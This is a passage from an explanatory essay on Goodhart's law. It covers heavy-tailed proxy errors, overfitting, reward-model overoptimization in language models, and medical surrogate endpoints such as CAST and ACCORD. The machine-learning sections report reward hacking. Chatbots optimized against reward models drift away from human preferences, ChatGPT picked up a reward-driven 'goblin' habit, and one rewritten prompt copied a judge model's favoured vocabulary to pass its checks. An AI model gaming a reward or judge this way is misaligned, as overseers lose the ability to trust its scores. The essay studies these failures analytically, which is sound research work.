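Selection can do worse than chance only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this dependence is very hard to notice. The goal is never above zero, and very bad options are rare. At every level of the goal, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so checking the proxy for bias and typical error size would reveal nothing wrong. But the worse an option is, the heavier the tail of its errors. As selection tightens, the top scorers are increasingly terrible options with enormous errors, and the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit.

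Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence between the goal and the discrepancy more systematically. They found that it does little damage when the two have a joint normal distribution and the goal varies more than the discrepancy.

They also give an example with a heavy tail, in which the goal averages 1 without selection and large errors fall mostly on options with a low goal. Selection then drives the goal towards zero, its minimum. If the chance of an error above a given size falls with the square of that size, a cutoff at 100 times the smallest error leaves the average goal at about one ten-thousandth. If the chance falls with the cube, making large errors rarer, the average goal is about one millionth. Rarer large errors therefore leave a lower goal, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent cases. This happens because only an option with a tiny goal can produce a huge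 error, and the goal has to be even smaller when such errors are rarer.

How heavy the tail is therefore matters less than which options have the largest errors. This weakens Maier and colleagues' argument that strong failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the discrepancy can grow in any direction the proxy doesn't constrain. Heavy tails alone would only return the goal to its baseline. The goal falls below that baseline only if the largest errors belong to bad options. That could well happen, particularly if a system gets its high scores by using up things people need, but the tail theorems don't show that it will.

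A proxy's errors may be worst where optimisation leads, because people usually choose a proxy after seeing it work under normal conditions, and optimisation moves them away from those conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant call this extremal failure. Sometimes the assumed relationship was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Sometimes the relationship itself changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its record would understate the worst storms. Even a large study of normal conditions wouldn't reveal either problem, since a thousand past cases provide very little evidence about the errors on a one-in-a-million option.

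### Changing how people and surroundings behave

Applicants change, at least slightly, if they know about the test in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant's two remaining types, causal and adversarial, cover proxies that stop working because someone acted on them.

In causal failure, the person using the proxy breaks its link with the goal. For example, a planner might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but putting many in one area changes the wind there, so the model no longer applies. Similarly, a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills improves their marks in two different tests but makes each mark a poorer guide to the other. In the most blatant case, a teacher changes the marks.

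Most of these actions make the proxy less informative without lowering the goal. Altering pupils' marks doesn't change how much they have learned. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about test-taking skills, which don't necessarily leave pupils worse off overall. An action does harm only if it damages the goal directly or takes up something needed to achieve it. Altering marks in a spreadsheet takes only a few minutes, so it doesn't reduce learning, but an afternoon of test practice may do so if it replaces an afternoon of science.

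Adversarial failure involves other people with their own aims. Suppose a university tries to rank applicants by ability but can't avoid also rewarding polished essays. A tutoring company that polishes essays can then influence who gets in. Its service might have had no value before the university's selection created demand for it, and it becomes more valuable as the university selects more strictly.

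Incentives can also change what people produce. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story of the cobra effect, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras to collect it, and there were eventually more cobras than before the reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". Before the reward, nobody had a reason to breed cobras, so a dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild, and no study of past cobra deaths could have shown otherwise. If the story is true, it is an unusually pure case of the strong form, because it requires only a way to earn the reward that makes the original problem worse, without a fixed budget or a heavy tail.

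People can also respond without meaning to. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, for example, simulated a recommender whose top-scoring version did badly on the real goal. In each of 100 rounds, the program recommends an item, the user answers whether they would have preferred more or less of some quality, and the program adjusts its next recommendation. The user's answers reflect both their underlying preference and everything the program has shown them so far.

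The proxy represents the user's underlying preference correctly but underestimates how quickly their taste drifts towards what they have already seen. After 50 recommendations, half of the user's taste is still their own according to the proxy, compared with only one eleventh in the simulated reality. The candidate programs differed only in how strongly they adjusted, and the one that scored best on the proxy adjusted less strongly than the one that scored best on the goal.

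El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude that testing an algorithm on a fixed set of past data isn't enough, since past data can't show how users will change in response to the algorithm. They also suspect that this kind of feedback tends to produce heavy-tailed errors. The discrepancies in their simulation look heavy-tailed, but they acknowledge that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real recommenders.

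### Signs to look for

Suppose a city plans to improve its bus service by fining the bus company for every late arrival. The goal is to get passengers where they are going, and the proxy is punctuality.

The city should start with what punctuality leaves out. The most important thing is probably that buses stop for the people waiting. They nearly always do now, so there is a lot to lose. Stopping also takes time, and late drivers have little to spare. If nothing prevents drivers from passing crowded stops, pickups could fall almost to zero, and a perfectly punctual bus that picked nobody up would be worse than today's service. This is a case of Actual Balance, so we should expect harm if the fines are high enough. The same fines would put much less at risk if drivers already ignored most stops.

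Next, the city could look at the extremes of its existing records by sending someone to ride the ten most punctual routes. A correlation between punctuality and passenger satisfaction across all routes is weak evidence about the most punctual ones. If those ten are well run, with some luck in the traffic, selecting hard for punctuality may be wasteful but probably won't do worse than choosing routes at random. If several are punctual because they leave people behind, punctuality overstates quality most on the worst routes, and rewarding the top of the ranking would favor those routes.

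Finally, the city should ask drivers and managers how they would avoid the fines, since past records can't include tricks that nobody had a reason to try. The company might adjust its clocks, which would make the figures inaccurate but leave passengers no worse off, or add ten minutes to every timetable, which would slow everyone down.

| What to check | Suggests harm | Suggests wasted effort at worst |
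|---|---|---|
| What the proxy leaves out | Something valuable and plentiful now, which competes with the proxy for time or money | Something that matters little, or that improves along with the proxy |
| The floor | Nothing stops it from falling almost to zero | A rule that someone enforces, or a physical limit, keeps it near today's level |
| The highest scorers | Several are worse than average | Most are at least average, though overrated |
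| Ways to raise the score | The easiest ones damage the goal | The easiest ones only falsify the record |
| People's habits and tastes | They shift in response to the proxy | They stay much as they were |

A single entry in the middle column can be enough, as the cobra story shows. As the city raises the fine, it can use these checks to identify what to count, which here is the number of people left standing at the stop. The checks don't show how large a fine is too large.

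## Overfitting and learned rewards: the pattern measured in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers can vary how much they train a model, measure the proxy and the goal each time, and keep an untouched copy of the starting model as the baseline. A city can't make a similar comparison by running the same buses under fifty different fines.

### Ten data points and three models

Sohl-Dickstein illustrates overfitting with a toy experiment in which three models learn from the same ten data points, each pairing an input with an output. The goal is to predict the output for new inputs, and the proxy is how closely a model's curve fits the ten points. The models differ in how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, they have.

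A model with 4 parameters can't fit all ten data points exactly, so it produces a smooth curve that passes near them. With 10 parameters, the curve passes through every point but swings to extremes elsewhere, and the model's predictions for new inputs are very poor. With 10,000 parameters, the curve also passes through every point but stays smooth in between.

A model with 10 parameters has only just enough to fit 10 points exactly. There is normally only one way to set them to do so, and the resulting fit can be strange. For example, suppose a shop sells apples and pears at 50p each. One customer buys 10 of each and pays £10. Another buys 10 apples and 11 pears, which should cost £10.50, but the cashier charges £12 by mistake. Three models learn the prices from these two bills and then predict the bill for 20 pears, which should be £10.

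| Parameters | What the model learns | Prediction for 20 pears |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a single price for all fruit | 54p each, which fits neither bill exactly | £10.75 |
| 2: a price for each fruit | Pears cost £2 and apples cost −£1, which fits both bills | £40 |
| 102: two prices, plus 100 surcharges for details of the second sale, such as the hour or the weather | Pears cost 51p, apples cost 49p and each surcharge is 1.5p, which fits both bills | £10.15 |

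The last row assumes that training picks the exact fit with the smallest parameter values, as common methods tend to do. The largest model can then spread the cashier's mistake across many surcharges that won't affect the next customer, while the two-parameter model has to put all of it into the price of fruit.

An untrained model that priced everything at zero would be £10 out. The two-parameter model is £30 out, so training on the bills made its predictions worse than no training would have, which is the strong form of Goodhart's law. The largest model also has a perfect proxy score but is only 15p out.

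When researchers plot error on new data against the size of the model, they often see it fall, rise to a peak near the size that can only just fit the training data, and then fall again. This pattern, called double descent, means that a more powerful optimiser can be safer than a weaker one. It complicates Sohl-Dickstein's claim that the choice of model mostly doesn't matter, and he concedes in a footnote that the claim "glosses over a lot of variation".

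Double descent doesn't refute the strong version, though. Making a model bigger differs from training it for longer, and Sohl-Dickstein maintains that performance on the goal still tends to improve and then get worse during training. The second descent also requires a fit that satisfies both the proxy and the goal. If the shop had overcharged for pears on every bill in its records, even the largest model would have learned the wrong price. The proxies that developers use to train chatbots can contain errors of this kind, which a larger model doesn't correct.

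### A reward model in place of people

Developers often train a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model learns to do this from people's choices between pairs of answers. Its score is the proxy, and people's actual preferences are the goal.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a test in which researchers trained several models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising each to a different degree against the same reward model. Paid labellers then compared the results with reference summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but labellers liked them less under heavier training, and the reward model's scores eventually became "anti-correlated with human preferences". This is good evidence that quality starts to fall beyond some point, but not that it falls below the baseline.

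Human judgments are too expensive to collect at hundreds of levels of optimization pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those comparisons. The gold model's score served as the goal, so they could measure it for any answer at almost no cost. Their language models belong to the GPT-3 generation and are long out of date, but later researchers have mostly copied the design.

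The researchers optimized for the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model wrote *n* answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they adjusted the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

They measured the pressure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is a kind of distance between the optimised model and the starting model. It divides the optimised model's probability of giving an answer by the starting model's, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the result over the optimised model's answers, so it is zero if nothing has changed. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a special case in which someone draws answers from the starting model until one falls in a chosen set. The KL is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in the set, so a probability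 of 1% gives a KL of about 4.6.

For best-of-*n*, KL is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, so moving far from the starting model takes very many answers.

### Where the curves peak and where they cross the baseline

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the average gold score *R* well if they wrote it in terms of *d*, the square root of KL:

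- Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The starting model's average score is zero, so *R* is the gain over the baseline. α sets how fast the gold score first improves, and β sets how strongly further pressure lowers it. Both depend on the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They warn that the other formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

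For best-of-*n*, the gold score changes with *d* at a rate of α − 2β*d*. The score peaks at α²/4β when *d* = α/2β, and returns to zero when *d* = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the rate is α − β − β ln *d*, so the score peaks when ln *d* = α/β − 1. It returns to zero when ln *d* = α/β, which is *e* (about 2.7) times as far out as the peak.

The table gives the gold score as a multiple of its highest value. KL is the square of *d*, so the distances look larger in KL.

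| *d*, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | −1.95 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | −8 | −1.55 |

On these curves, optimizing any proxy with a positive β far enough will do harm, but this can take a very large number of answers. If the gold score peaks when the proxy chooses among 100 answers, it returns to the baseline at four times the KL, which requires about 5 million answers to every question. If the peak comes at 1,000 answers, the return takes about 50 billion. Even the experiment with 60,000 answers could have reached the baseline only with a proxy so poor that the gold score peaked at about 32 answers.

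Reinforcement learning can go much further. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL of about 10 before the true objective started to fall, so the curve would cross the baseline at a KL of about 74. The 2020 summarisation study included a model trained to a KL of 250. If the curve held that far out, a big assumption, that model would fall below the baseline by three times the peak gain.

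### Did the gold score fall below its start?

Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and later decline, but they don't say that any measured average ended below zero. The "unbounded loss of utility" they mention is the limit of the fitted formulas, not something they observed.

They also show what best-of-*n* did with one question: "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers sampled | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
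|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels and clams, at length | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score fell a long way when optimizing for the proxy replaced the right answer with a tornado. It stayed above its starting value mainly because the first answer was so bad. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. It is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgment, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

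Other researchers have found the same rise and fall in other experiments. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement among human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the pattern in methods that learn from people's preferences without training a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit the results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the goal.

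These studies generally define overoptimisation by the turning point, so a count of overoptimised runs wouldn't show how many did harm. Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot is still the clearest measured case of a fall below the baseline in a setup like this. It shows that the strong form can happen with learned rewards, but not how often.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. They had seen this happen in other experiments. But independent errors with a heavy tail could also explain a decline that stops at the baseline.

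### Four shapes, and sometimes more

A rise followed by a fall isn't the only possibility. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied methods such as best-of-*n* that choose among answers without retraining the model. They list four shapes that the true reward, their name for the goal, can follow as pressure increases:

- It improves throughout.
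- It improves and then declines, which they call reward hacking.
- It declines and then improves, which they call reward grokking.
- It declines from the start.

Only the last of these guarantees harm at every level of optimization pressure. "Reward hacking" in this sense means optimizing past the point where the true reward starts to fall, and the true reward may still be well above its baseline.

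Their theorem says that the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. As they state it, the theorem covers any true reward that is bounded and never negative, which is too broad. Suppose we rank all possible answers by proxy score. Good answers, worth 1, occupy the range from the 50th to the 90th percentile and the top 0.1%. All the others are worth 0. The average value of the chosen answer then turns twice:

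| Answers sampled | Average value of the chosen answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

Someone who stopped at 30 answers would see a clear example of the strong form, even though continuing to 5,000 would give much better results. The theorem does hold if answers get steadily better and then steadily worse as their proxy scores rise, or the reverse. Many reward models probably fit this pattern when averaged over many questions, but this needs checking.

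With enough samples, best-of-*n* returns only the answers at the top of the proxy's ranking. It then does harm only if those answers are worse than an ordinary answer from the starting model. A developer can check this by having people judge a few hundred of each.

In one of Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy agree perfectly with the true reward except among its top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. The true reward rose and then collapsed as *n*, the number of answers sampled, grew. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5% of answers, a gentler selection method gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-*n* from around 50 samples onwards.

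The size of a proxy's errors is a poor guide to how performance changes as the proxy is optimized. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The selection method also matters. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-*n* that limits how far it strays from the starting model, and proves that its performance doesn't fall as *n* grows.

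### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons held up better, but they had no neat formula for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain over the baseline can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

Here σ is the spread of the gold scores, *K* is the KL allowed, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets limits the gain.

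Suppose *p* is 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain stops rising at a KL of about 4.1, which best-of-*n* reaches with about 165 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, it stops rising at about 8.7, which takes roughly 16,000 answers. A hundred times as much data justifies choosing among about a hundred times as many answers, but it raises the limit on the gain by only 45%.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they tried values of *n* up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score. These peaks didn't grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation, while *M* explained only 57.1%. Plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth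 more firmly than the square root specifically.

The experiments measured the height of the peak but not the fall after it, so they don't show when a proxy does harm. In the proof, the proxy gives each answer its expected gold score given the comparisons, so maximising it harder can never lower the expected gold score. Once the comparisons provide no more information, the gain levels off, as in the weak form. The goal can fall on average only if the proxy is overconfident about answers it has little evidence on, as real reward models often are.

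### Errors that help

Some errors in a proxy can improve the result. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the simplest version of their setup, training pushes up an answer in proportion to its current probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. Training can therefore push up a common, mediocre answer faster than a rare, excellent one.

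In one example, the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the rest −1. Suppose the starting model gives the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time. The average reward is then −0.8. The push towards each answer is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the best answer and 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre one, nearly nine times as strong. The model soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and training becomes very slow because the model rarely produces any other answer.

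Now suppose the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1. Its push becomes slightly negative, and the model moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved by this mistake can be as long as you like if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof covers a simplified model that answers a single question, but they saw a similar effect in a real one. They trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, half marks for following either sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one, while a reward for following both taught it both. (In some other cases, half marks worked better.)

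A beneficial error of this kind changes how quickly training reaches a good result, but it doesn't fix a proxy that ranks a terrible answer first. The model that got stuck on the mediocre answer was still far better than its baseline, so its failure was an example of the weak form of Goodhart's law.

Results from Shang and colleagues weaken the case for using a reward model's accuracy as a warning sign. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models gave better results. Even an improved measure of accuracy, which they designed to ignore errors unlikely to do harm, had a correlation below 0.4 with improvement in the goal, and in some settings the correlation was negative.

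### Cases from deployed systems

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. Staff traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The habit also spread to answers without that personality, although the reward had never applied to them.

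In this case, a flawed proxy changed a product that a huge number of people use. It isn't a test of the strong form, because OpenAI doesn't report whether the answers became less useful, and an occasional mention of a goblin may do no harm. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that reward hacking in large models rarely looks like a total collapse, and that more often the model learns to look good to whatever is scoring it.

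Wahi reports figures for both the proxy and the goal in a production system that looked for defects. An automatic process rewrote the instructions given to a language model, and a second model judged the reasons the first gave for its findings. One rewrite copied the vocabulary the judge favoured, and the share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision, the share of reported defects that were real, didn't change, so by that measure the rewrite didn't damage the goal.

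## Treatment targets in medicine

Medicine's closest equivalent to machine learning's untouched copy of a model is the untreated group in a randomised trial. Researchers randomly choose which patients get a treatment that improves some measurement, then count the deaths in both groups. If the groups are large, the untreated one is a good baseline.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that replaces a clinical endpoint and is supposed to predict it. *Addressing clinical uncertainties in ATMP reimbursement*, a review of how European health systems assess gene and cell therapies, describes a clinical endpoint as a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions or survives". Surrogates give results sooner and from fewer patients, and when a disease is deadly, it may be wrong to make patients wait for survival data. *Pathologic Complete Response and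 Survival in Rectal Cancer* reports that 71% of US drug approvals between 2006 and 2022 relied on surrogates.

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, early heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that could suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them prevented deaths.

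The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients who had at least six extra heartbeats an hour but few or no symptoms. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. The drug had therefore already improved the proxy in everyone in the drug group.

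During follow-up, which averaged ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebos. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. The final count, according to Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, but according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, they later had to stop that trial too because more patients were dying on the drug.

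CAST is a very clear case of the strong form. Patients whose extra beats were suppressed were more than twice as likely to die as similar patients who went untreated. But the trial compared only treatment with no treatment, so it can't show whether milder suppression would have helped. Treatment may have been harmful from the first tablet, with no turning point.

The most likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the extra beats were mainly a sign of danger rather than its cause. A heart attack leaves damaged muscle, which can cause both the extra beats and sudden death. A drug that suppresses the beats doesn't repair the muscle. This is the causal type of failure described earlier, and on its own it would have made the treatment useless but not deadly.

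The drugs must also have done some harm that explains the deaths. Before the trial, safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. About two-thirds of the deaths in CAST were from arrhythmia. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* adds that rhythm problems and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common with the drugs as without them, but were more often fatal with them. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes this to scar tissue and areas of heart muscle still short of blood, at a time when few patients had an operation to restore the supply.

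Randomisation supports the claim that the drugs caused the deaths, but it doesn't establish that more detailed account. Cardiologists also disagree about which other patients the result applies to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that guidelines wrongly applied the result to people with quite different heart conditions, although the trial studied only heart-attack survivors.

### Pushing blood sugar towards normal

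Doctors monitor type 2 diabetes by measuring HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin that has sugar attached. It reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. People with a higher HbA1c have more heart attacks and strokes. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to a normal level would prevent them.

*Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reports results for 10,251 patients who had heart disease or were at high risk of it. They started with a median HbA1c of 8.1%. Doctors aimed for less than 6.0% in the intensive group and 7.0 to 7.9% in the standard group. After a year the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%, so the intensive group missed its target but improved the proxy a great deal.

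The researchers ended the intensive treatment after an average of three and a half years, by which time 257 of the 5,128 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 of the 5,123 in the standard group. This is about one extra death for every 95 patients. The evidence is much weaker than in CAST, because the 22% increase in the risk of death had a margin of error from 1% to 46%.

ACCORD also had no untreated group for comparison. The standard group took drugs to lower its blood sugar too, only less aggressively. The trial therefore shows overoptimisation in high-risk patients, at least while the treatment lasted. It doesn't show that they would have been better off with no treatment for their blood sugar, so it isn't a demonstrated case of the strong form.

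*Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) followed the survivors after they had returned to ordinary care. Over about nine years from the start of the trial, the two groups no longer differed clearly in deaths from any cause, although deaths from heart disease and strokes remained 20% more likely in the intensive group. The intensive treatment had also reduced non-fatal heart attacks during the trial, so it would have looked like a success to someone who counted only those.

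Low blood sugar was an obvious possible explanation for the extra deaths, since it can cause seizures, coma and heart damage. Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010) checked this against the trial's records in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*. Episodes severe enough to need another person's help affected 15.9% of the intensive group and 5.0% of the standard group, and patients who had one were more likely to die. But most of the extra deaths were among patients who never had such an episode, of whom 4.7% died in the intensive group and 3.6% in the standard group. Reviewers who didn't know which treatment each patient had received judged that low blood sugar was definitely involved in only one of 451 deaths.

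Bonds and colleagues conclude that severe low blood sugar doesn't appear to explain the difference in deaths. That seems right for episodes people noticed, but a fatal episode during sleep might go unrecorded. The more recent review *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* still says the deaths are considered "to be related to hypoglycemia".

Intensive treatment looked more dangerous than standard treatment only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%, not among those who reached the lowest levels. If low HbA1c itself had been the problem, we would expect the opposite. Perhaps the harm came from doctors adding more and more drugs for patients who weren't responding, or perhaps those patients were sicker in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The researchers randomized treatment but not how well patients responded to it, so the trial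 can't show which explanation is right.

Other trials also suggest that the glucose level itself is not the explanation. The figures below are from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, with the intensive group first in each pair.

| Trial | Patients | HbA1c at the start | HbA1c at the end | Severe low blood sugar | Deaths with intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 8.1% | 6.4% v 7.5% | 16.2% v 5.1% | 22% higher |
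| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 7.2% | 6.4% v 7.0% | 2.7% v 1.0% | 7% lower, possibly by chance |
| VADT | 1,791 | 9.5% | 6.9% v 8.4% | 21.1% v 9.9% | 6.5% higher, possibly by chance |

ADVANCE reached the same HbA1c as ACCORD without any sign of extra deaths. Its patients started closer to normal, so doctors had to lower their HbA1c by only 0.8 points, compared with 1.7 in ACCORD. This suggests that the same proxy value can be safe or dangerous depending on how far someone had to move the proxy to reach it, which a doctor who looks only at the value could easily miss.

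### How often surrogates mislead

Famous failures are poor evidence of how often surrogates fail. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists several others, including some reversals like CAST. Hormone replacement therapy improved blood fats in women after menopause but raised their rates of heart attack and death. Fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis, but they had more fractures. The list also includes PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, but its only fault is that changes in it don't reliably predict longer survival. That alone would make PSA a useless proxy rather than a harmful one.

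*Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* cites a review of cancer drugs approved on surrogate endpoints, only 14% of which were later shown to lengthen survival. The other 86% were not necessarily ineffective, let alone harmful. Deaths take longer to accumulate than changes in a tumour, so a trial can easily be too small to detect a real effect on survival.

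*Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulates trials of cancer screening in which the surrogate, the number of cancers found at an advanced stage, is valid by design. The trials detected the improvement in the surrogate 76% of the time, but the matching fall in deaths reached statistical significance only 37% of the time.

A better test is to pool many randomised trials and see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also extend life most. It is not enough to check whether patients with better readings live longer, since patients with fewer extra heartbeats did. Germany's assessment institute treats a surrogate as highly reliable only if the correlation between treatments' effects on the surrogate and on survival is almost certainly at least 0.85, and as invalid if it is almost certainly no more than 0.70. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit*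 adds that researchers should repeat the check for each class of drug. This is sensible because two drugs can change the same marker in different ways, and only one of them may improve the patient's health.

Assessors often lack evidence that a surrogate endpoint predicts the final outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 cancer appraisals by NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund. Of the 37 surrogates discussed, randomised trials supported 11, and the appraisals reported the strength of the association with the final outcome for only six. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration can grant faster approval based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* notes that later trials of some drugs approved on incompletely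 validated surrogates failed to confirm a survival benefit or contradicted it.

### The penalty for readmissions

The drugs in CAST did suppress the extra heartbeats, but not by improving the patients' health. An auditor could have checked every recording and found nothing wrong. Hospital targets can also fail in the adversarial way, when staff improve a number by changing whom they treat or what they record. An audit can often uncover such manipulation, but it won't necessarily show that patients were harmed.

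In 2010 the US government announced a penalty for hospitals whose patients too often returned within 30 days of going home. It covered patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, who had heart failure, heart attacks or pneumonia. The penalty began in October 2012, and *Reducing Heart Failure Hospital Readmissions* puts the maximum for the first year at 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments. A hospital could avoid the penalty by treating people better the first time, or by refusing a bed to someone who came back and needed one.

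In an early study of heart failure, readmissions fell from 20.0% to 18.4% while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, according to the research-summary site 2 Minute Medicine. This was only a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show what caused the rise in deaths.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, allowed for the existing trend in deaths by dividing 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 into four periods, two before the program's announcement and two after. Deaths in the 30 days after discharge for heart failure were already rising, by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods. They rose by another 0.49 points from the second period to the third, and by 0.52 from the third to the fourth. The 0.49-point rise was 0.22 points more than if the old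 trend had continued, or about one extra death for every 450 patients discharged. Pneumonia deaths also rose faster than before, while heart-attack deaths fell after the announcement.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After*, used similar Medicare data and reached the opposite conclusion. They tracked monthly deaths and checked whether the trend changed when the government announced the penalty or when it took effect. The readmission trend turned sharply downwards at the announcement. Heart-failure deaths after discharge had been climbing since about 2007, and their trend did not change significantly at either date.

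The two results are closer than they seem. Khera and colleagues estimate that the monthly rise in deaths went from 0.004 to 0.010 percentage points after the announcement, a change small enough that chance could produce it. But at the top of their margin of error, deaths over the next 30 months would have averaged about 0.2 points above the old trend, which is roughly what Wadhera and colleagues found. So Khera and colleagues didn't detect the harm, but they didn't quite rule it out.

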